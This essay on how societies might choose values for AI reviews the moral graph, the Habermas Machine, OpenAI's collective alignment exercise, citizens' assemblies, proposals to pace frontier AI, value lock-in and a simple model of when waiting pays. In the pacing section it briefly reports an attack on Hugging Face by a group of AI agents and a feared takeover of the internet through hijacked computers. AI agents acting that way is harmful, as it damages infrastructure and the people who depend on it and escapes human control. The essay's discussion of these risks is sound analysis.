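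Klingefjord and colleagues call one value *wiser* than another in a given context if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The first value might clarify what really mattered about the second, or balance it with something else that matters. For example, participants judged that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

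The researchers collected such judgements by having GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, then asking participants whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have each been judged wiser once, so counting votes would give a tie. PageRank passes some of A's score on to D, so with the usual settings B gets 0.18, A gets 0.34 and D gets 0.47. A value can therefore reach the top without many direct votes. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an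 abortion herself, rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts, though it is only one example.

The method's main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have been responding partly to the storytelling, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases could affect the result. A test would be to have GPT-4 write a story in the opposite direction for each pair and show it to other people. If they also said the person had become wiser, the arrow would be little evidence that one value is wiser than the other. The graph contained only one small circle of the kind Condorcet described, but this is limited reassurance because participants judged only the changes GPT-4 proposed.

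It is also unclear how much disagreement the method resolved. When the researchers couldn't reconcile two values, which happened about 4% of the time, they left the conflict out of the graph. Participants were also deciding how a chatbot should talk to a girl who was considering an abortion, not whether abortion is wrong. People on both sides could agree that it should help her find someone wise to talk to, but disagree about what that person should tell her. Still, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work.

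### Drafting a statement for a group

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

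The machine works with small groups, usually of five, whose members never talk to each other. Each member writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the members also rank. Arrow's theorem applies to these elections too, but members can at least reject a bad result by criticising it.

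In one experiment, 75 groups each had a human mediator as well as the machine. The human mediators were participants, not professionals, and the researchers had trained them and promised them a bonus for popular statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, though the comparison covered only first drafts. In other experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time.

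The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scored 60 points and a three-to-two split scored 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. They did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so something about the mediation seems to have mattered. In divided groups, an average of 29% of members held the minority view. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms had some effect. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

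An AI mediator could sway people's views through slanted statements. Tessler and colleagues looked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Because the same mediator wrote for every group, a slant could have moved them all in the same direction. The researchers found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the side its members moved towards, but the estimate was slightly positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The evidence against such an effect would be stronger if groups with mediators built from different language models moved the same way.

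*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises a different worry about fairness, that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Every member would still get one vote in the simulated election, but some of those votes would be predicted wrongly. The machine also doesn't check facts, so it may write a polished statement that repeats a group's mistaken opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation, but this design mostly removes them.

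### Comparing preferences with a company's rules

OpenAI has used public input to revise the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It first ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) then reported a larger exercise, again with about 1,000 people, who lived in 19 countries and could all read English. About a third of them lived in the United States.

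Participants each saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four answers to each request and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

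OpenAI's researchers and a language model separately turned these differences into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's reason for making the final decision itself is partly sound, because someone comparing four answers to one political question can't easily see what would happen if millions of people used the same model for targeted persuasion. But a company can have other reasons to reject a rule, and participants had no way to overrule it. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them to future research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described this kind of feedback as helping to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That is a lot to claim for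 a process in which one company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss an issue at length and make recommendations. In an early example on AI, a jury of 24 people in Ireland considered its use in healthcare from September to December 2024. They called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

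EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case, an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177, about one in forty of those contacted, were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more educated than the survey's other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery, which corrected much of the difference in education but only some of the political difference.

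Participants spent the first weekend listening to experts and politicians and identifying eight groups of issues. On the second weekend they chose the five they thought most important and wrote 20 proposals, settling some disagreements by vote. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit which decisions AI systems can make on their own. These participants had more control over the agenda than those in the online trials, who mostly responded to questions or statements that others had supplied.

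The organisers still chose the speakers, and a professor from EPFL's AI centre gave the opening talk. By the end, participants viewed AI more favourably on average, and one of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. The organisers did not necessarily steer them towards these views, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But they may have, so it would be useful for a different institution to run a second assembly.

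Other bodies have taken up the method or asked for it:

- The European Commission convened about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to discuss democracy, with AI among the topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work.
- An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
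- A one-day meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh led to another such call, in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.
- Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process.

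### How the methods compare

| Trial | Who took part | Deliberation | Deep disagreement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Online voting, no discussion | Left out rules that either group widely rejected | An experimental model and one principle for Claude 3 |
| Moral graph | 500 US adults | About 15 minutes, mostly with a chatbot | Left out conflicts it could not reconcile | None on a deployed model |
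| Habermas Machine's assembly | 200 UK residents | Three hours of writing and ranking | Could describe both sides in one statement | None on policy |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranking answers alone | Left for later research | Changes to the Model Spec that OpenAI selected |
| Swiss assembly | 40 residents | Four days in person, with experts | Votes among participants | Advice only |

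The political scientist James Fishkin argued that it is hard to combine mass participation, equal influence and serious deliberation. The table supports his argument, and none of the groups in it could represent humanity. The Swiss participants deliberated most, but there were only 40 of them. OpenAI reached the most countries, but outside the United States it heard from an average of fewer than 40 people per country, all of whom could read English.

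None of the AI trials gave participants the power to decide. But public deliberation can change a system that matters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the example of the rules for allocating kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over how to weigh factors such as medical urgency and the years of life a transplant would add. The process took 20 years, but it produced a new algorithm with ten variables and made participants settle actual trade-offs, which the AI trials mostly avoided.

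*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a faster way to give citizens real power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of submissions. Companies could ignore the choice, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three. This would give the council considerable influence without a law binding every developer. The council would still choose from constitutions written by others, many of them AI companies, though members of the public could submit one if they gathered 100,000 signatures.

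In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would remove the conflict of interest in OpenAI's exercise, but the assembly would then have to persuade those same companies and governments to carry out its decisions.

### Shared values or a fair procedure

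The best evidence of shared values is that different methods found some of the same ones. Americans voting on Polis put objectivity and honesty into their constitution, and people in OpenAI's exercise mostly agreed with its rules on both. But these are standards for a helpful assistant, and people who agree on them may want very different things for their societies. Agreement also tends to shrink as questions get more specific. Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly eight in ten Americans think the government urgently needs to pursue AI regulation, but there is little consensus on how to regulate AI or whom to trust to do it.

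It is unknown whether the shared values are stable. None of the reported results comes from asking the same people the same questions again months later, or after they had seen a model apply their principles to difficult cases. The shifts in the Habermas Machine's assembly could reflect better understanding or could fade within weeks.

The evidence is somewhat better that people will accept a procedure they consider fair. Most participants in the moral graph trial approved of the result whether or not their own value ranked first, and the Swiss participants rated their final report 10.4 out of 11. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a group statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, not because they agree with all of it. This would fit Gabriel's argument that the task is to find fair principles. It also requires less than an overlapping consensus, since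 people could accept the outcome without holding the same principles.

However, accepting a result is easy when it has no consequences. Someone who thinks abortion is murder loses nothing when a research project ranks another person's value above theirs, but might feel differently if every major chatbot followed that value. The people who approved had also taken part, and in the Swiss case had been willing to spend four days on the subject. A better test would be to let a panel set a real rule for a year, then ask people who had voted against it, and people who had never been invited, whether they accepted it.

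## Deciding core values when time is short

Patients, doctors and advocates took twenty years to settle how to allocate kidneys. Many people who build the most capable AI systems think society has far less time to decide what those systems should serve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

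### Buying time or settling values

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a group of AI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

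He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make AI systems safer. He also wanted the public to have time to deliberate about how to use AI. His plan would therefore give people more time to decide on values, but it leaves that decision open.

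In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is already a judgement about whose values should shape the technology. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds little argument for that confidence. Mowshowitz also reports that companies have not yet given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

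In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had made a more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, so that society would have "the option to buy time". Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people can want that option without thinking anyone should use it yet. The signatories also had different reasons. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted people to know that others saw a possible need for coordination, while Laura Weidinger wanted the technology to serve the public interest. Such an incompletely theorised agreement might not survive a decision about what to do with the time.

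The accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September doesn't give people more time to choose values for AI or settle what those values should be. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the process. These steps are meant to give the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended", but each company still decides what its models are intended to do. The accord does imply a few limits, since the controls should prevent models from hacking and cover biological and chemical threats. Trump described it as "almost like a constitution", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that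 nobody can enforce it in court.

The United States and China came closer to settling a value. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Those measures could make it easier to buy time later. But after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had also agreed on a limit: humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not take major military actions on its own.

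Even this limit is vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute takes part in the decision in some sense. The more specific wording also comes from Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi said more generally that AI should remain under human control.

Opponents of a slowdown think it would mainly help their rivals. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese commentators were suspicious of Amodei's plan too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest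 Test* quotes an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

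If AI development went ahead at full speed, values would be decided by whatever customers, voters and armies happen to reward, and by the few organisations that build the systems.

### Value lock-in and the year 1800

The philosopher William MacAskill popularised the term *value lock-in* in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, last for an extremely long time. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that people have long worried that technology could fix values and relations of authority. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could do this more thoroughly than anything before it. Rulers have always died, and their successors have had their own aims. Software does not age and can be copied exactly, so a group that controlled very capable AI could have its aims enforced long after its members died.

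Suppose people in 1800 had built a superintelligent AI and aligned it with the values accepted around them. It would have permitted slavery. The builders might have called this a success because the AI did what they wanted, but almost everyone today would call it a catastrophe. The example worries people because future generations may think as badly of something we accept now.

The builders' mistake would have come partly from whom they asked. Nearly 900,000 people in the United States were enslaved in 1800, and they did not accept slavery. By 1860, more than half of South Carolina's population was enslaved, so a vote there that included everyone might well have ended slavery. The builders could have avoided this part of the mistake without discovering anything new about morality. But a fair vote would not have protected anyone whom most people, free or enslaved, were willing to mistreat.

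An AI given an open-ended goal, such as the good of humanity, might have come to reject slavery without changing that goal, but only if the goal already counted the slaves' good equally. People often hold a value without knowing all it implies, and the AI might likewise have learned how much slaves suffered and that forced labour discourages invention. An AI told to maximise cotton production would have kept slavery if that produced more cotton, however much it learned. Gabriel makes the related point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that, in practice, people can align AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself.

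Those beliefs can improve, so one could try to build an AI that improves with them. *ProgressGym* (2024) trained 18 language models on historical texts from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, to test whether a method can follow changes in moral views, predict the next change and manage the influence that people and AI have on each other's values. Even a method that could foresee abolition from the texts of 1750 would also need to tell progress from other change. Theories of racial superiority became more elaborate in the nineteenth century, and an AI that extended that trend would have made things worse. Most of the surviving texts also come from people who could read and publish, which few slaves could.

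An AI that followed people's current beliefs in 1800 might also have kept those beliefs from ever changing. Abolition came about partly because slaves rebelled and escaped, and because their allies could print pamphlets and organise. An AI that enforced the accepted values of the day might have caught every fugitive and stopped every pamphlet.

### The long reflection

If present values are likely to contain serious mistakes, people could postpone the largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, and then take a long time, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best. Ord and MacAskill call this period the *long reflection*. Ord wants people to be confident enough of the broad direction before they take each irreversible step, but he does not want everyone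 to wait for a final answer.

MacAskill has since developed a broader idea, *viatopia*, at the research organisation Forethought. Viatopia is a state of society that is on course for a very good future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In a similar way, a girl who doesn't know what career she wants can still learn to read, look after her health and avoid debt. A long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. Another might be a world in which catastrophe is unlikely, power is widely spread, and groups with different moral views try out their own ways of living. Aiming for viatopia makes choosing collective goals more manageable, but people must still judge which futures are good enough to keep within reach, and they will disagree about some of them.

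Delay also harms some people more than others. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a slowdown in medical research would lead to similar deaths in other families. Delay also benefits people who are already powerful, since they stay in charge while everyone reflects. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing everyone from taking irreversible steps for so long would require a very strong world government, which might become permanent. This objection applies less to viatopia than to a worldwide moratorium, but someone would still have to stop any one group from seizing control.

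It is also unclear whether reflection would lead people to agree. As with coherent extrapolated volition, people who begin with different ideals may move further apart as they think. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that full agreement may not happen, and suggest that trade could partly make up for it. If one group wants to keep the Earth wild and another wants to build cities in space, both could get nearly all they want. Trade helps much less when one group sees what another wants as an atrocity. It could even do harm if groups learned to gain concessions by threatening to do what others most hate.

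### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose a group can choose its values now, with a 60% chance of choosing well, or reflect first, which would raise the chance to 80%. A good choice is worth 100 and a bad one 0. If the group waits, there is a probability *d* that someone else decides first, an outcome that the group values at 20. These numbers are only an illustration. The expected values are

decide now: 0.6 × 100 = 60

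wait: (1 − *d*) × 0.8 × 100 + *d* × 20 = 80 − 60*d*

Waiting is better only if *d* is below one third. If the other party has a 10% chance of acting in any given year, the total chance is 27% after three years and 34% after four. Waiting is therefore better if the group reflects for three years, but not if it reflects for four.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Decide now | Wait | Waiting is better if *d* is below |
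|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 − 60*d* | 33% |
| The other party's decision is worth 50 | 60 | 80 − 30*d* | 67% |
| The other party's decision is worth 0 | 60 | 80 − 80*d* | 25% |
| Reflection raises the chance only to 65% | 60 | 65 − 45*d* | 11% |
| The group can later correct half its bad choices | 80 | 90 − 70*d* | 14% |

A group can wait longer if it sees its rival as only somewhat worse than itself, but it should hardly wait at all if it doubts that reflection helps. The last row matters most for how people should decide. A group with a good chance of correcting its mistakes later gives up less by deciding now, so it has less reason to wait.

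In the model, *d* is fixed, but in reality it depends on what the other party expects. If two groups both give the other's decision a value of 20, each may rush because it fears the other will, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies in this position. Many of their leaders think a slowdown may be needed, but no company can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. Outside evaluators could lower *d* for all of them by letting each company see whether its competitors were keeping their word.

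The model also leaves out how delay harms people who would have benefited sooner. It uses the group's own standards to evaluate every outcome, so a group with terrible values could use the same calculation to justify hurrying. And it assumes that the group must decide everything at once, when the group could settle a few matters now and leave the rest for later.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

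The United Nations wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain. Its Commission on Human Rights, set up in 1946 and chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, began work on the declaration in 1947, and the General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948. Although the Cold War was beginning and the Soviet Union had been blockading West Berlin since June, 48 countries voted for the declaration and none against, with eight abstaining.

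The drafters managed this partly by leaving out their reasons. One draft of the first article said that nature endows people with reason and conscience, and Brazil's delegation wanted to mention God. The final text mentions neither nature nor God. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had meanwhile asked philosophers and other thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part, reported that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

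Working quickly and leaving out the reasons for the rights had drawbacks. The declaration was not legally binding. Governments did not agree on two binding treaties until 1966, and those came into force only in 1976. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because it objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa because it was introducing apartheid. The UN had only 58 members, since most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule. So the vote shows that governments can agree quickly on a list of rights when it requires little of them. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree as quickly on rules that a very capable AI system would enforce. Still, the text gave later campaigners a standard that their own governments had accepted, and it banned slavery without exception, which no such list would have done in 1800.

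### Constitutions written in a crisis

Political leaders have often had to write lasting rules in a hurry. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the political theorist Jon Elster observed that constitutions should ideally come from calm discussion, because they are meant to last, but that people seldom write one except after a war, a revolution or an economic crisis, when fear and anger are strong. In calmer times, few people see a need to replace their constitution. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to postpone decisions about AI until conditions improve, because people may not make those decisions without the pressure that distorts them.

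To limit the damage, Elster suggested that a specially elected assembly should write the constitution, because legislators tend to give too much power to the legislature. By the same reasoning, the companies that signed the White House accord were badly placed to write their own rules. Elster also compared the American convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of noisy crowds. Secrecy made it easier for delegates to compromise and change their minds, but also to strike bargains that served their own interests. Public debate forced speakers to appeal to the common good but encouraged them to show off. He therefore recommended private committees followed by public debate. He also suggested delaying the date on which a constitution takes effect, so that its authors cannot easily foresee which rules will favour them. That would be hard to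 do with AI, because the technology might be very different by the time the rules applied.

### A full set of values, a few limits or a procedure

A full set of values gives the most guidance. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day meets cases that a short list does not cover, so AI companies already write long documents about how their models should behave. The companies can also revise these documents, which makes mistakes less harmful. The danger is in making one such document permanent and applying it to everyone. People in 1800 would have written slavery into theirs. Public consultations so far have found agreement mostly on how a helpful assistant should behave, which is a small part of what a society would need.

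It is easier to agree on a few limits than on a full set of values. Trump and Xi could agree on a limit for military AI while competing over nearly everything else. A limit can also include conditions for lifting it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed it. Such a ban specifies much less about what people should value than a full set of values would, but people would still have to decide who counts as a scientist and how much support is enough.

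Limits can also protect the wrong thing. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule until then. The framers needed the southern states to join, and the ban on amendments was part of what they conceded. A short list of limits for AI could contain similar bargains, such as a promise never to interfere with how a government uses AI on its own citizens.

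The remaining strategy is to settle only how people will revise their decisions. South Africa came close to this as apartheid ended. In 1993 the negotiating parties agreed on an interim constitution and on 34 principles that the final one had to respect. An elected assembly then wrote the final text. The new Constitutional Court rejected the first version in September 1996 because it did not meet all the principles, and approved an amended one that December. The parties could leave some questions open while they still feared civil war, and voters helped choose who would settle them.

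But South Africa's procedure depended on its principles. Without them, a majority could have used its first victory to make its power permanent. MacAskill calls this a lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to keep a larger set of values open. For AI, that suggests combining a procedure for revision with the few limits it needs to keep working, such as protection for critics and a ban on using AI to seize power. The drafters could leave most other values open, but they would still be making a substantial choice, and someone who believes God has already settled how people should live has good reason to see it as a choice against her.

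Such a combination does best in the waiting model when mistakes are easy to correct, and worst when another party is about to act alone, because a procedure for revision doesn't help against a rival who ignores it. The combination could also fail slowly through gradual disempowerment, if citizens kept the right to revise their rules but lost the means to make anyone comply. South Africa's assembly rewrote its text when the court rejected it, and none of the parties there was strong enough to govern safely without the others, but a company or state with a large lead in AI might be strong enough to do so.
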